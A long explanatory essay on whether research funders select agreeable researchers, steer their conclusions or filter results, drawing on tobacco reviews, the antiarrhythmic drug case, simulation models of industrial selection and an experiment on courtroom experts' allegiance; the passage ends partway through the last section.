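# Do funders pick researchers who already agree with them, or change what researchers conclude?

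## Why is it hard to tell selection from steering?

Funding bias, also called sponsorship bias or the funding effect, is the tendency of research to support the interests of whoever paid for it. Social scientists first noticed it in the mid-1980s, when they compared drug studies funded by companies with similar studies funded by governments and nonprofit organisations. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy, recounts this history in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012), along with later findings of the same pattern in research on tobacco and toxic chemicals. The cause is less settled. A company may fund scientists who already hold views it likes, or the money may change what scientists conclude, and the published papers can look the same either way. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because companies that build the most capable models fund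 some of the outside research on whether those models are safe.

Reviews of passive smoking show how strongly conclusions can be associated with industry ties. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. It counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and 29 of those had affiliated authors. According to Catalog of Bias, in *Industry Sponsorship bias*, 31 of the 106 reviews had affiliated authors and 75 did not. So 29 of 31 affiliated reviews (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of 75 unaffiliated ones (13%).

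The agreement gap is the share of funded work that favours the funder minus the share of unfunded work that does. If we use affiliation as a stand-in for funding, the gap here is 80 percentage points, far more than the average sponsorship effect in medicine. Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's topic, year of publication, peer review and quality, which two assessors rated without knowing who had written the article. Only affiliation still predicted the no-harm conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 and a wide confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5. Catalog of Bias describes this as "almost 90 times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. Affiliated articles were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion (94% against 13%).

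Most of the industry-affiliated authors turned out to be wrong about passive smoking. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 16 meta-analyses and found that passive smoking significantly raises the risk of eleven diseases or health problems. But we can't tell from a wrong conclusion how its author reached it, or whether the industry's money influenced it.

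### Four explanations

Selection means that the funder chooses researchers whose views or methods already favour it, or that such researchers choose the funder, and nobody's conclusions change. Steering means that funding, or the hope of it, changes what a given researcher studies, finds or says. Result filtering means that researchers produce unfavourable results, but somebody blocks publication of those results or declines to promote them. Shared evidence means that the funder and the researcher agree because both respond to the same facts or come from the same community, and money has no influence.

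The tobacco companies' internal documents, many of them released through litigation, contain traces of the first three. In February 1988 Sharon Boyse, a scientist at British American Tobacco, took notes at a London meeting where its rival Philip Morris explained how it recruited scientific consultants on passive smoking. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* reproduces parts of the notes. Lawyers or local coordinators would ask scientists whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They would then collect CVs and drop the "obvious 'anti-smokers'", which is selection. Philip Morris's scientists would set the general direction of the research and lawyers would remove sensitive areas, which is steering, at least of what the consultants studied.

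*Tobacco industry efforts at discrediting scientific knowledge of environmental tobacco smoke* (2001), a review of internal documents mainly from 1985 to 1995, describes the same combination of sympathetic scientists and strong influence by lawyers over which research to pursue. It also documents how the industry filtered results by keeping its own scientists' unfavourable research from becoming public.

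Shared evidence probably explains little of this gap, because the unaffiliated reviewers could read the same literature and 87% of them found harm. In other fields it could explain a lot. A drug company that abandons weak compounds early will mostly sponsor trials of drugs that work, so even honest trials will favour the company. Krimsky calls the funding effect "merely a symptom" of whatever produces the different outcomes, and argues that social scientists should not assume by default that bias is the cause.

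The documents are good evidence that selection, steering and filtering all happened, but much weaker evidence of how much each contributed to the 80 points. They also partly conflict on selection. According to Boyse's notes, the ideal recruit had no previous connection with tobacco companies and no previous record on the main health issue. But Steven Parrish, a Philip Morris executive, said in a deposition excerpted on the wiki SourceWatch that the programme was an effort to find scientists who "had expressed points of view" on passive smoking and would repeat them in public. Parrish's account describes only selection, which is also the more comfortable account for a company in litigation. If Boyse's is closer to the truth, later investigators have no earlier view to compare with the later one for any scientist who had never written about passive smoking before signing up.

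### Splitting the gap in two

The difficulty is easier to see in symbols. Let $F = 1$ for researchers who receive the company's money and $F = 0$ for those who don't. For any researcher, let $Y_1$ be the share of studies that would favour the company if the researcher had the money, and $Y_0$ the share that would favour it if the same researcher did not. Writing $E$ for an average, the agreement gap is

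$$E[Y_1 \mid F=1] - E[Y_0 \mid F=0].$$

Now add and subtract $E[Y_0 \mid F=1]$, the favourable share that the funded researchers would have produced without the funding:

$$\text{gap} = \big(E[Y_1 \mid F=1] - E[Y_0 \mid F=1]\big) + \big(E[Y_0 \mid F=1] - E[Y_0 \mid F=0]\big).$$

The agreement gap equals the effect of funding on those who received it, plus the difference that would have existed without funding. Steering belongs to the first part, and selection and shared evidence belong to the second. If we count only published studies, result filtering also belongs to the first part, even though no researcher changed a conclusion. If we count all completed studies, result filtering no longer contributes to the gap.

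Selection and steering are hard to tell apart because nobody observes the middle quantity, $E[Y_0 \mid F=1]$. It enters the two brackets with opposite signs, so raising one's guess by ten points moves ten points from steering to selection and leaves the total unchanged. In the passive-smoking reviews, if the affiliated authors would have found no harm 13% of the time had they never dealt with the industry, the whole 80-point difference is steering or filtering. If they would have found no harm 94% of the time, none of it is. The counts are consistent with either figure and with anything in between.

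Controlling for an article's topic, year, quality and peer-review status doesn't help separate selection from steering, because none of these captures what the researchers would have concluded anyway. The definition of affiliation also doesn't take timing into account, so a sceptic whom the industry invited to a symposium because of an earlier sceptical paper counts the same as a scientist who became sceptical after a grant. Lisa Bero, who co-authored the 1998 study, said at a workshop that comparisons of this kind show that funding bias exists but don't explain how it comes about (National Academies, *Do Sponsoring Organizations Influence Research?*, 2023).

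### A hundred researchers

Suppose 100 researchers each study a company's product once. Fifty of them get results that favour the company 80% of the time and the other fifty 20% of the time, perhaps because they prefer different methods. Without company money, half of the studies favour the company.

In the selection case, the company funds 20 researchers from the first group and influences nobody. Funded work is favourable 80% of the time. The other 80 researchers include 30 from the first group and 50 from the second, so their work is favourable (30 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2) / 80, or 42.5%, of the time. The agreement gap is 37.5 points.

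In the steering case, the company picks 20 researchers at random. They would have averaged 50% without the money, but the money raises their rate to 87.5%. The rest stay at 50%, so the gap is again 37.5 points.

Withholding unfavourable results can produce the same pattern as selection or steering. Suppose a company funds 20 researchers at random, changes none of their conclusions, and withholds six of every seven unfavourable results. If half of the studies are favourable, then seven favourable studies and one unfavourable study are published out of every 14 funded, so 87.5% of the published studies are favourable.

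| Case | Funded work favourable | Unfunded work favourable | Agreement gap | All published studies | All published studies if funding doubles output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 80% | 42.5% | 37.5 points | 50% | 55% |
| Steering | 87.5% | 50% | 37.5 points | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Result filtering | 87.5% | 50% | 37.5 points | 54.7% | 58.3% |

The levels differ slightly between selection and the other two cases, but this difference would help only an analyst who already knew that the field's rate without funding was 50%. In real fields, that rate isn't known in advance.

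The last two columns show the effect on the literature as a whole. If funded researchers produce no more than they would have anyway, selection doesn't change the overall balance, and half of all studies still favour the company. But funding usually increases output. If it doubles output, the 20 funded researchers produce 40 of 120 studies. Under selection, 32 of those 40 are favourable, as are 34 of the other 80, which makes 55% overall. Under steering, the figures are 35 of the 40 and 40 of the other 80, or 62.5% overall. Steering does more harm in this example, but selection also skews the literature, without changing any researcher's mind. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.

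### What happens when grants come up for renewal

Selection and steering are even harder to tell apart because funders usually decide more than once whether to support a researcher. Renewal pressure is the chance that an unfavourable result will end the funding. It can lead to selection, if the funder drops the researcher, or to steering, if the researcher anticipates this and adjusts to avoid it.

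The first of these can work quickly. Suppose the company funds 20 of the same 100 researchers, ten chosen at random from each group, and then drops everyone whose study comes out unfavourable. On average, eight researchers from the friendly group and two from the other keep their funding. The expected rate of favourable results among those who remain is 68%, up from 50%. After a second round it is about 76%. No researcher has changed, yet the company's grantees produce favourable results more often with each round, much as they would if they were learning what the company wanted to hear.

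There is some support for both selection and steering, but the two sources here don't measure either. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) give an example of a professional conflict in which drug companies might be more likely to keep a consultant whose earlier findings helped them. Catalog of Bias suggests that the effect of a negative trial on future funding may contribute to sponsorship bias, even when researchers keep full control of the study.

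### What turns on the difference

How far to discount a single study depends partly on which explanation is right. Under selection, a reader who already knows a researcher's habits learns nothing more from the funding, so any discount applies equally to that person's unfunded papers. Under steering, the discount is for the grant's influence, so papers the researcher wrote before receiving or hoping for the grant need none. If the funder and researcher agree because they share the same evidence, there may be nothing to correct.

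With result filtering, a reader can check every published paper and find nothing wrong. Catalog of Bias describes a 2008 study of antidepressant trials by Erick Turner and colleagues. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had judged 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared with a favourable spin and only three appeared as negative. So the FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 48 of the 51 published ones (94%) looked positive. Most of the error comes from the missing papers, so discounting the 37 sound ones would be the wrong way to correct it.

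Readers already discount research with conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues showed economists and a representative sample of Americans the main finding of a paper, asked how far they believed it, and then disclosed a randomly chosen conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. Readers presumably suspect some conflicts before anyone discloses them, so the team also estimated how much less a conflicted paper changes readers' minds than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict. They put this discount at 39%. It was 13% for authors with a history of publishing in one direction and 58% for papers using restricted data whose owner kept a right to review the results, so respondents worried much more about a company's control over the results than about an author's existing commitments. These numbers measure what readers believe, and a uniform 39% discount would be too harsh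 in some of the cases above and too lenient in others.

Selection gives no reason to doubt a researcher's integrity, and steering gives less reason than people often assume. Barrios and colleagues stress that research involves many judgement calls, and that motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one would like to be true, can bias those calls without any dishonesty. They point out that trust fell by 44% when the author had received $1 million and by 37% when the author had received only $10,000, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers mainly sell their results. I would expect the amount to matter little under selection too, because if a payment of any size marks an author as someone the company already liked, a larger payment adds little information.

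The right reform also depends on the cause. Selection calls for changing who picks the grantees, steering for changing what the funder can do to them afterwards, and filtering for requiring studies to be registered and published. In the example of the hundred researchers, a contract guaranteeing complete independence would not help in the selection case, because the funded researchers were already independent. The company in the steering case already chose grantees at random, so drawing them by lot would make no difference.

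### Why disclosures and denials don't settle it

Readers can learn from a disclosure statement that the author was funded ($F = 1$), but not what the author would have concluded without the money, and seldom when the author's views took shape or whom the funder passed over. Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, argues that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, because disclosure alone only turns "secrecy of bias" into "openness of bias". Readers may also distrust the statements. Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and found that only 2% believed academic economists disclose their conflicts appropriately.

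A dispute over a 2003 paper in the British Medical Journal shows that full disclosure and a firm denial can establish little. James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat followed Californians from 1960 to 1998 and found no significant link between passive smoking and deaths from tobacco-related disease. The American Cancer Society started the study, and a University of California programme paid for part of the follow-up. After that programme declined to continue, the Center for Indoor Air Research, funded mainly by US tobacco companies, paid for the rest. The paper reported all this and added that Enstrom had taken industry money because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom (2007) insists that the industry played no part in the conduct, writing or publication of the paper and didn't know it was coming out.

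In *The limits of competing interest disclosures*, Bero, Glantz and Hong (2005) compared the paper's disclosure with internal tobacco documents. They found that the disclosure met the journal's requirements but left out long-standing financial and working relationships that the documents revealed. Glantz had been among the paper's most prominent critics. Their finding shows that the disclosure was incomplete, but not that the relationship altered a result.

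Even if Enstrom's denial is entirely true, an industry body that picks up a project after another funder has dropped it, and then leaves the investigator alone, may still be selecting. The denial also can't rule out steering through motivated reasoning, because people don't notice themselves doing it. Enstrom can't know what would have happened if the first funder had said yes. Honest researchers would deny any influence whether a company had selected them, steered them without their noticing, or buried other people's results, so a denial doesn't help much in telling these cases apart.

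Hope of future money is even harder to disclose, since there may be no payment to declare. The National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023) summarises a talk at the same workshop in which Adrian Hernandez, a clinical researcher at Duke University, described such a situation. A very large drug trial had ended with fairly neutral results, and its sponsor lost interest. Hernandez, then a young investigator, still had a valuable dataset that other companies might one day pay to use, which may have given him an unconscious motive to ask questions those companies would like. He said that influence from a future sponsor can be large and is much harder to track than influence from a present one.

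## Can a funder tilt a field without changing anyone's mind?

Researchers in any real field learn from one another's results and train their successors, which the example of the hundred researchers left out. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that this lets a company bias a whole field without changing the views of anyone it pays. They say this requires that researchers start out with different methods, that the field reward merit, and that the company be able to choose whom to fund. The two philosophers support their argument with a disaster from the history of heart medicine and a computer simulation.

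### The antiarrhythmic drugs

In the 1970s cardiologists knew that arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, often preceded early death in heart attack survivors. Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, proposed in 1979 that suppressing the arrhythmias might prevent some of these deaths. But he warned that the available drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. The Harvard group graded patients by risk, treated only those at high risk, and judged drugs by whether patients survived.

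Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it reduced the number of irregular heartbeats. This is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A drug could suppress the irregular beats and still kill the patient. But these trials took only days or weeks, while survival trials took years and cost far more.

The drug companies approached Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers convened a conference on how the FDA should evaluate these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive", another argued against using Lown's grading system in research, and Morganroth explained how to analyse arrhythmia data. Researchers with other views attended but didn't present. In *The Fundamental Antagonism*, a doctoral dissertation with a longer account of these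 events, Holman (2015) estimates that treating only Lown's severe cases would have excluded nearly 85% of the patients the manufacturers hoped to reach.

During the early 1980s the companies kept paying for studies of arrhythmia suppression, and suppression slowly became the default measure, even among researchers without industry money. Then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) organised the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which compared the drugs with a placebo and counted deaths. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide, two of the drugs tested, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

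Holman and Bruner think the companies hired researchers for opinions they already held and didn't corrupt anyone. They point out that Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, and that many industry-funded researchers took leading roles in CAST. In their view, the companies' money made these researchers productive and influential after hiring them. Morganroth and others like him wrote textbooks, organised symposia and sat on FDA advisory panels.

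### What happened to Winkle

Winkle, a cardiologist at Stanford, was testing encainide when a patient developed a rapid heartbeat that standard treatment could not reverse. According to Holman, Winkle reviewed 140 other cases and found another ten serious incidents, some of them fatal. Three journals rejected the resulting paper before the *American Heart Journal*, whose editor Winkle knew, published it.

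Holman and Bruner write that drug companies then cancelled their contracts with Winkle. In the dissertation, 3M, the maker of flecainide, instead broke off talks about future trials, and no company hired Winkle for research again. In both accounts, companies dropped a researcher after an unfavourable result, which is selection at renewal.

The same decision could have influenced other researchers. A cardiologist who saw a strange heart rhythm in a company's trial, and who knew what had happened at Stanford, could work out that reporting it might put their funding at risk. This could have happened without Winkle changing any of his conclusions. But neither account names anyone who held back a finding for this reason, and Holman says that nobody attacked Winkle in public, so it isn't clear how many colleagues knew.

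Winkle's change of mind also weakens the evidence about Morganroth. The two started from similar positions, and Winkle became more critical as the dangers emerged. Morganroth's methods were the same in 1986 as in 1978, so the money didn't move Morganroth towards the companies, but without it Morganroth might have become more critical too. Funding that makes a researcher slower to respond to bad news steers that researcher, even though the papers look the same before and after. But Winkle also had industry funding when the problems appeared, and he still published them.

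### How the simulation works

Holman and Bruner worried that readers would suspect unconscious influence in any real case, so they simulated a community in which it is impossible. They started from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which each researcher chooses between two actions, such as giving a drug and withholding it, and each action succeeds with some probability. In every round, the researchers try the action they think is better, count the successes, and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

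Holman and Bruner made three changes to this model:

- Researchers differ in productivity. Each one starts with somewhere between 50 and 100 trials per round, drawn at random.
- Researchers differ in method. Withholding the drug succeeds 50% of the time on average and giving it succeeds 45% of the time, but each researcher $i$ has personal success rates, $p_A^i$ for withholding and $p_B^i$ for giving it. The computer draws these from normal distributions centred on 0.50 and 0.45 with variance $\sigma^2$. One can think of a researcher with a high $p_B^i$ as someone who counts a suppressed arrhythmia as a success.
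- Researchers leave and newcomers replace them. In each round there is a 2% chance of a departure. The newcomer gets random beliefs and random productivity, but inherits the methods of an existing researcher, as a student might from a supervisor.

The chance of inheriting from researcher $k$ is proportional to the number of trials $E_k$ that $k$ runs:

$$P(\text{newcomer learns from } k) = \frac{E_k}{\sum_n E_n}.$$

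The company funds researcher $i$ if

$$p_B^i > p_B + T,$$

where $p_B$ is 0.45 and the threshold $T$ is 0.03 in the main simulations. So it funds anyone whose methods make the drug succeed more than 48% of the time. This isn't a very demanding standard, since withholding the drug succeeds 50% of the time on average, and some of the funded researchers will still find that patients do better without it. Each grant pays for $F$ extra trials per round. Holman and Bruner ran communities of 20 researchers with $F$ set to 0, 20 and 100.

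The grants change only how many trials recipients run, not their methods or how they interpret the data. With more trials, recipients have more influence on their colleagues' beliefs and are more likely to train the next newcomer.

To see the size of the second effect, suppose five of the 20 researchers qualify for funding and everyone starts with the average of 75 trials.

| Extra trials per grant | Trials by the five funded researchers | Trials by the other fifteen | Chance that a newcomer learns from one of the five |
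|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 375 | 1,125 | about 25% |
| 20 | 475 | 1,125 | about 30% |
| 100 | 875 | 1,125 | about 44% |

Newcomers who inherit a favourable method qualify for grants themselves, so the advantage compounds.

### What Holman and Bruner found

Without industry funding, the community becomes less reliable as its methods become more diverse. At moderate values of $\sigma^2$, many runs end with everyone giving the inferior drug. Even small industry grants make this outcome more likely, and larger grants make it more likely still. Holman and Bruner report the same pattern in both densely and sparsely connected networks.

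If all researchers use the same methods ($\sigma^2 = 0$), every researcher's success rate with the drug is exactly 0.45. Nobody reaches the 0.48 threshold, so the company funds no one and has no influence. More researchers reach the threshold as methods vary more. About one in 740 does when the standard deviation is 0.01, and about 27% do when it is 0.05. In the second case, assuming that the two success rates are independent, 57% of the funded researchers have methods that make the drug look better than no treatment, compared with 12% of the unfunded ones. The company finds these methods already in use and pays for more of them.

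This suggests that a regulator could limit industrial selection by setting the methods researchers must use. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, makes a version of this argument about the rules for bringing drugs to market. An FDA requirement for survival trials would have helped with the antiarrhythmic drugs. But the FDA relied on expert opinion when it accepted the surrogate endpoint, and the experts had formed that opinion at the conference the manufacturers organised.

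Funding changes the minds of the recipients' colleagues, though not the recipients' own methods. The colleagues see more data from methods that make the drug look better than it is, and they take those data at face value. A community that discounted results from such methods would be harder to mislead.

Bias becomes harder to detect with the agreement gap as a favoured method spreads to researchers without company money, because their results start to resemble the funded ones and the gap shrinks. In the antiarrhythmic case, researchers with no industry funding were using arrhythmia suppression by 1986. A comparison of funded and unfunded studies at that point could have found little difference even though the whole field was wrong.

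### When public money makes it worse

An obvious remedy is to add an independent funder. Holman and Bruner modelled one on the US National Science Foundation. Under its "meritocratic" policy, the agency funds every researcher who runs more than 75 trials per round, including trials that the company paid for. Under its "selective" policy, the agency also requires more than 75 trials but doesn't count the company's. In these runs, the company's grants paid for 20 extra trials and its threshold $T$ was 0.04.

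The meritocratic policy made the community less reliable. Productivity starts out evenly spread between 50 and 100, so half the researchers without company money pass the agency's test. A company grant raises the range to between 70 and 120, and 90% of recipients pass. The agency has no preference for the drug, but its money goes disproportionately to researchers the company had already picked.

The selective policy gives both groups the same 50% chance. Suppose again that companies fund five of 20 researchers, and that an agency grant pays for 100 extra trials. Before the grant, the five run about 30% of all trials. The meritocratic policy raises their share to 33%, while the selective policy lowers it to 28%. As the agency's grants grow, the shares approach 37.5% and 25%, respectively.

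The 25% is what the five would have had if neither funder existed. The selective policy therefore dilutes the company's influence without favouring better methods, and a community with very diverse methods can still settle on the wrong answer. Holman and Bruner nevertheless found that the policy made their simulated community significantly more reliable.

Real agencies don't just count trials, and one that judged quality well might avoid the problem. But it would have to notice that a respectable method was misleading, and the NIH apparently didn't for some time. Holman and Bruner note that many of the industry-funded researchers in the antiarrhythmic case also held NIH grants. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) points out a practical difficulty with the selective policy. The simulated agency knows which trials the company paid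 for, but a real one would depend on disclosures, which are often unreliable.

### Does the company need to know whom to pick?

The same two critics' more basic objection is that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows every researcher's success rate before it spends anything. No real funder has that information, so the bias may appear only because the simulated company has it.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto therefore built a model in which the company starts out ignorant and has to learn which scientists to fund. The model contains 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds. The company funds some of the scientists and sees only their results. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a favourable result and less likely after an unfavourable one, which is renewal pressure working only through selection. Half of the time the company chooses at random, because otherwise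 it commits too early to scientists who got a favourable result by luck.

Industrial selection appeared anyway. When the company was the only funder, scientists quickly moved away from the true hypothesis, and when methods were very diverse, the company could persuade them of the false one. A second funder that gave out money at random slowed this shift, and the company then needed more diversity to succeed. The model probably exaggerates the power of any funder because only funded scientists produce results in it, but the company's initial knowledge clearly doesn't cause the effect.

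The objection is also weaker than it looks for the antiarrhythmic drugs, because the companies didn't need to know anyone's success rate. They only needed to read Morganroth's and Winkle's 1978 papers and see that both measured arrhythmias instead of deaths.

### Misleading the public with other people's results

A company can also influence the researchers' audience instead of the researchers themselves. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled two tobacco industry tactics, both forms of result filtering. In selective sharing, the company promotes independent studies that support its position. In 1954, for example, the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In biased production, the company runs its own studies and publishes only the ones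 it likes.

Weatherall and colleagues use a similar network of Bayesian scientists, who are trying to find out whether a new treatment is better than an old one that works half the time. The new treatment is only slightly better. They added policy makers, who listen to some of the scientists and do no research themselves, and a propagandist, who passes on to the policy makers only the results that favour the old treatment. All the scientists are honest and use sound methods.

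Some studies mislead by chance, and a propagandist can use them. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will have fewer than five successes and make the new treatment look worse than the old one. If 20 scientists test it, about five studies per round will be misleading. The share falls to about 13% with 100 patients per study, and to below 0.1% with 1,000.

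Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war. On average, each round changes a policy maker's confidence $B_t$ in the new treatment roughly as follows:

$$B_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times B_t,$$

where $Y_S$, the effect of hearing from scientists, is above 1 and $Y_P$, the effect of the propagandist, is below 1. If the product is below 1, confidence falls even as the scientists approach the truth. Under many settings the scientists all became more than 99% sure that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it wasn't. Policy makers did better when they consulted more scientists and when the studies were larger. In the basic version they could count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing this weakened the propagandist but left the overall pattern in place.

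Biased production worked best when the studies were as small as possible. A company that can afford 1,000 patients could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the roughly 450 in which the new treatment failed. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new treatment, leaving the company with nothing to publish. Selective sharing can work even better, particularly in a large field with a hard question, because other people pay for the research and nobody can dismiss it as industry science.

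The agreement gap would miss selective sharing, since the company funds no research and there is no funded work to compare. Weatherall and colleagues also expect selective sharing to reinforce industrial selection, because grants increase the supply of favourable results and promotion then brings those results to more people.

The research a funder favours can be correct. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of lung cancer drew attention away from cigarettes. *Industrial Distraction* (2025) analyses this technique, using Coca-Cola's funding of exercise research as an example. In such cases the funder selects research by topic, so checking each study for errors won't reveal the selection.

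### How well the case supports the model

These simulations show that selection or filtering would be enough to mislead people, but not that either one did. Weatherall and colleagues say that modelling alone can't establish what the tobacco industry's efforts achieved, and they rely on historical work for that. Results from such models can also depend on the settings. Zollman's best-known finding was that scientists may reach the truth more reliably if they communicate less, but *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that this holds only when the problem is hard, for instance because there are few scientists or the difference between the options is small.

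So much of the evidence has to come from the history, and a good deal of that history comes from one book, Thomas Moore's *Deadly Medicine* (1995). Holman says the dissertation's account draws heavily on Moore, and Holman and Bruner cite Moore for Winkle's cancelled contracts, the careers of the favoured researchers and their NIH grants. Lown's warnings, Morganroth's methods in 1978 and 1986 and the CAST results have independent support in the medical literature. Holman also disagrees with Moore in places, for example over whether the case for suppressing arrhythmias rested on mere correlation.

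Moore's claim about the number of deaths is disputed. Holman and Bruner repeat an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) compared US coronary death rates with sales of the drugs from 1982 to 1991. Deaths fell steadily throughout, and the team concluded that 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year would have shown up as a departure from the trend. Anderson and Pratt had both published research on these drugs before CAST, so they weren't disinterested. In any case, their analysis has no bearing on how the companies chose researchers.

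Besides selection, the filtering and promotion of results also played a part, and could have misled doctors even if the companies had chosen their researchers at random. According to Holman, 28 trials that failed to show that suppressing arrhythmias saved lives got little publicity, and manufacturers didn't advertise company trials that ended early because too many patients died. 3M published the same trial six times with different academics as lead authors.

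Some of the evidence went missing without pressure from a company. In a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, John Hampton, a cardiologist in Nottingham, recalls a 1980 trial of a related drug, lorcainide. Nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. Hampton's team put the difference down to chance, several journals rejected the paper, and the researchers moved on to more fashionable treatments. They published the results in 1993. The manufacturer had dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial.

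The case involves so many causes that people tend to see the one they already favor. In *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, Sung and Holman (2023) observe that one philosopher uses it to show that reasoning from biological mechanisms is unreliable, others to show that doctors paid too little attention to mechanisms, and Holman to show the influence of industry. They recommend taking positions on cases before the outcome is known.

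Holman was also less certain about selection in 2015 than Holman and Bruner were two years later. Holman wrote in the dissertation that it is often difficult to tell whether experts on the FDA's panels held commercially useful views because they worked for industry or worked for industry because they held those views. The simulation can't resolve this, because Holman and Bruner ruled out steering when they built it. If they had let each grant raise the recipient's $p_B^i$ a little, newcomers would still have inherited the inflated rates, and the community would have drifted towards the drug as it did under selection.

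## Do experts judge differently when told which side hired them?

Holman and Bruner simulated a community in which money could not change anyone's methods. An experiment can instead rule out selection by assigning experts to sides at random. If experts on the two sides then reach consistently different conclusions, the assignment must be the cause. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini, Lucy Guarnera and Katrina Rufino ran such an experiment on courtroom experts in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

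### Opposing experts in real cases

Some US states can confine sex offenders in a mental hospital after their prison terms end, if a court finds them likely to offend again. The outcome of the hearing often depends on a dispute between psychologists, each paid by one side. Many of these psychologists use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) to rate offenders on traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The maximum score is 40, and 30 is the usual threshold for psychopathy.

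In research settings, trained raters agree closely when they score the same person on the PCL-R. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* gives intraclass correlations of .86 to .94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But in 2008, Murrie and colleagues compared opposing experts in Texas trials and found a correlation of only .39. In such proceedings, prosecution experts gave offenders an average score of about 24, while defence experts gave the same offenders about 18.

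In *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings*, Meeks, Turner and colleagues (2009) found the same tendency on other instruments. Opposing experts agreed more on the Static-99 (.64), which relies mostly on facts in an offender's record, than on the PCL-R (.42). The differences often favoured the side paying the expert, a pattern Murrie and Boccaccini call adversarial allegiance.

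Lawyers could have produced all of this without any expert changing a score. *Do Some Evaluators Report Consistently Higher or Lower PCL-R Scores Than Others?* (Boccaccini, Turner and Murrie, 2008) examined the scores 20 evaluators gave 321 offenders, and the averages of two busy evaluators were almost ten points apart. Some of that difference may reflect the offenders each of them saw. But if it came mostly from their scoring habits, a prosecutor who always hired the harsher evaluator and a defence lawyer who always hired the milder one would create a gap larger than the six points above. Lawyers can also commission an assessment and then not call its author to testify, which is result filtering.

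The disputed cases may also have been unusually hard to score, if defence lawyers sought second opinions mainly on such offenders. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012), two independent raters rescored 44 offenders from the Texas sample whom both sides had assessed. The raters agreed almost perfectly with each other (.95) but very little with the prosecution's experts (.29) or the defence's (.14). In another 44 cases, where only the state had an expert, they agreed with that expert much more (.63).

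### How the experiment worked

Murrie's team offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99R. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score files for what they thought was a real agency. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 returned. The other ten dropped out before they could learn which side they would be on, so their absence can't explain a difference between the sides.

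A retired lawyer then met each participant for about 15 minutes, posing as a defence lawyer for half of them and as a prosecutor for the rest. A 2013 blog post, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them*, describes the script. The lawyer told the defence's experts that not every sex offender is a high risk, and told the prosecution's experts that the offenders who came to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. The lawyer also hinted to both groups at future work if the consultation went well, which put the experts under mild pressure to get hired again.

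Every participant received $400 from a National Science Foundation grant and scored the same offenders. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the four files contained real court, police and prison records, plus an invented interview transcript. Pacific Standard says that only some participants scored the fourth offender, who was very low in psychopathy. Both sides read identical files, so the evidence can't explain a difference between their scores. Lawyers also couldn't discard scores that hurt their case.

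The team paid 108 participants, the number given in the published abstract, and threw out the data from four who guessed the truth. That would leave 104, but Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, gives the sample as 99, so the analysis probably excluded a few more.

### How far the scores moved

On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's experts did. To compare instruments with different scales, researchers use Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within a group:

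$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_P - \bar{x}_D}{s}.$$

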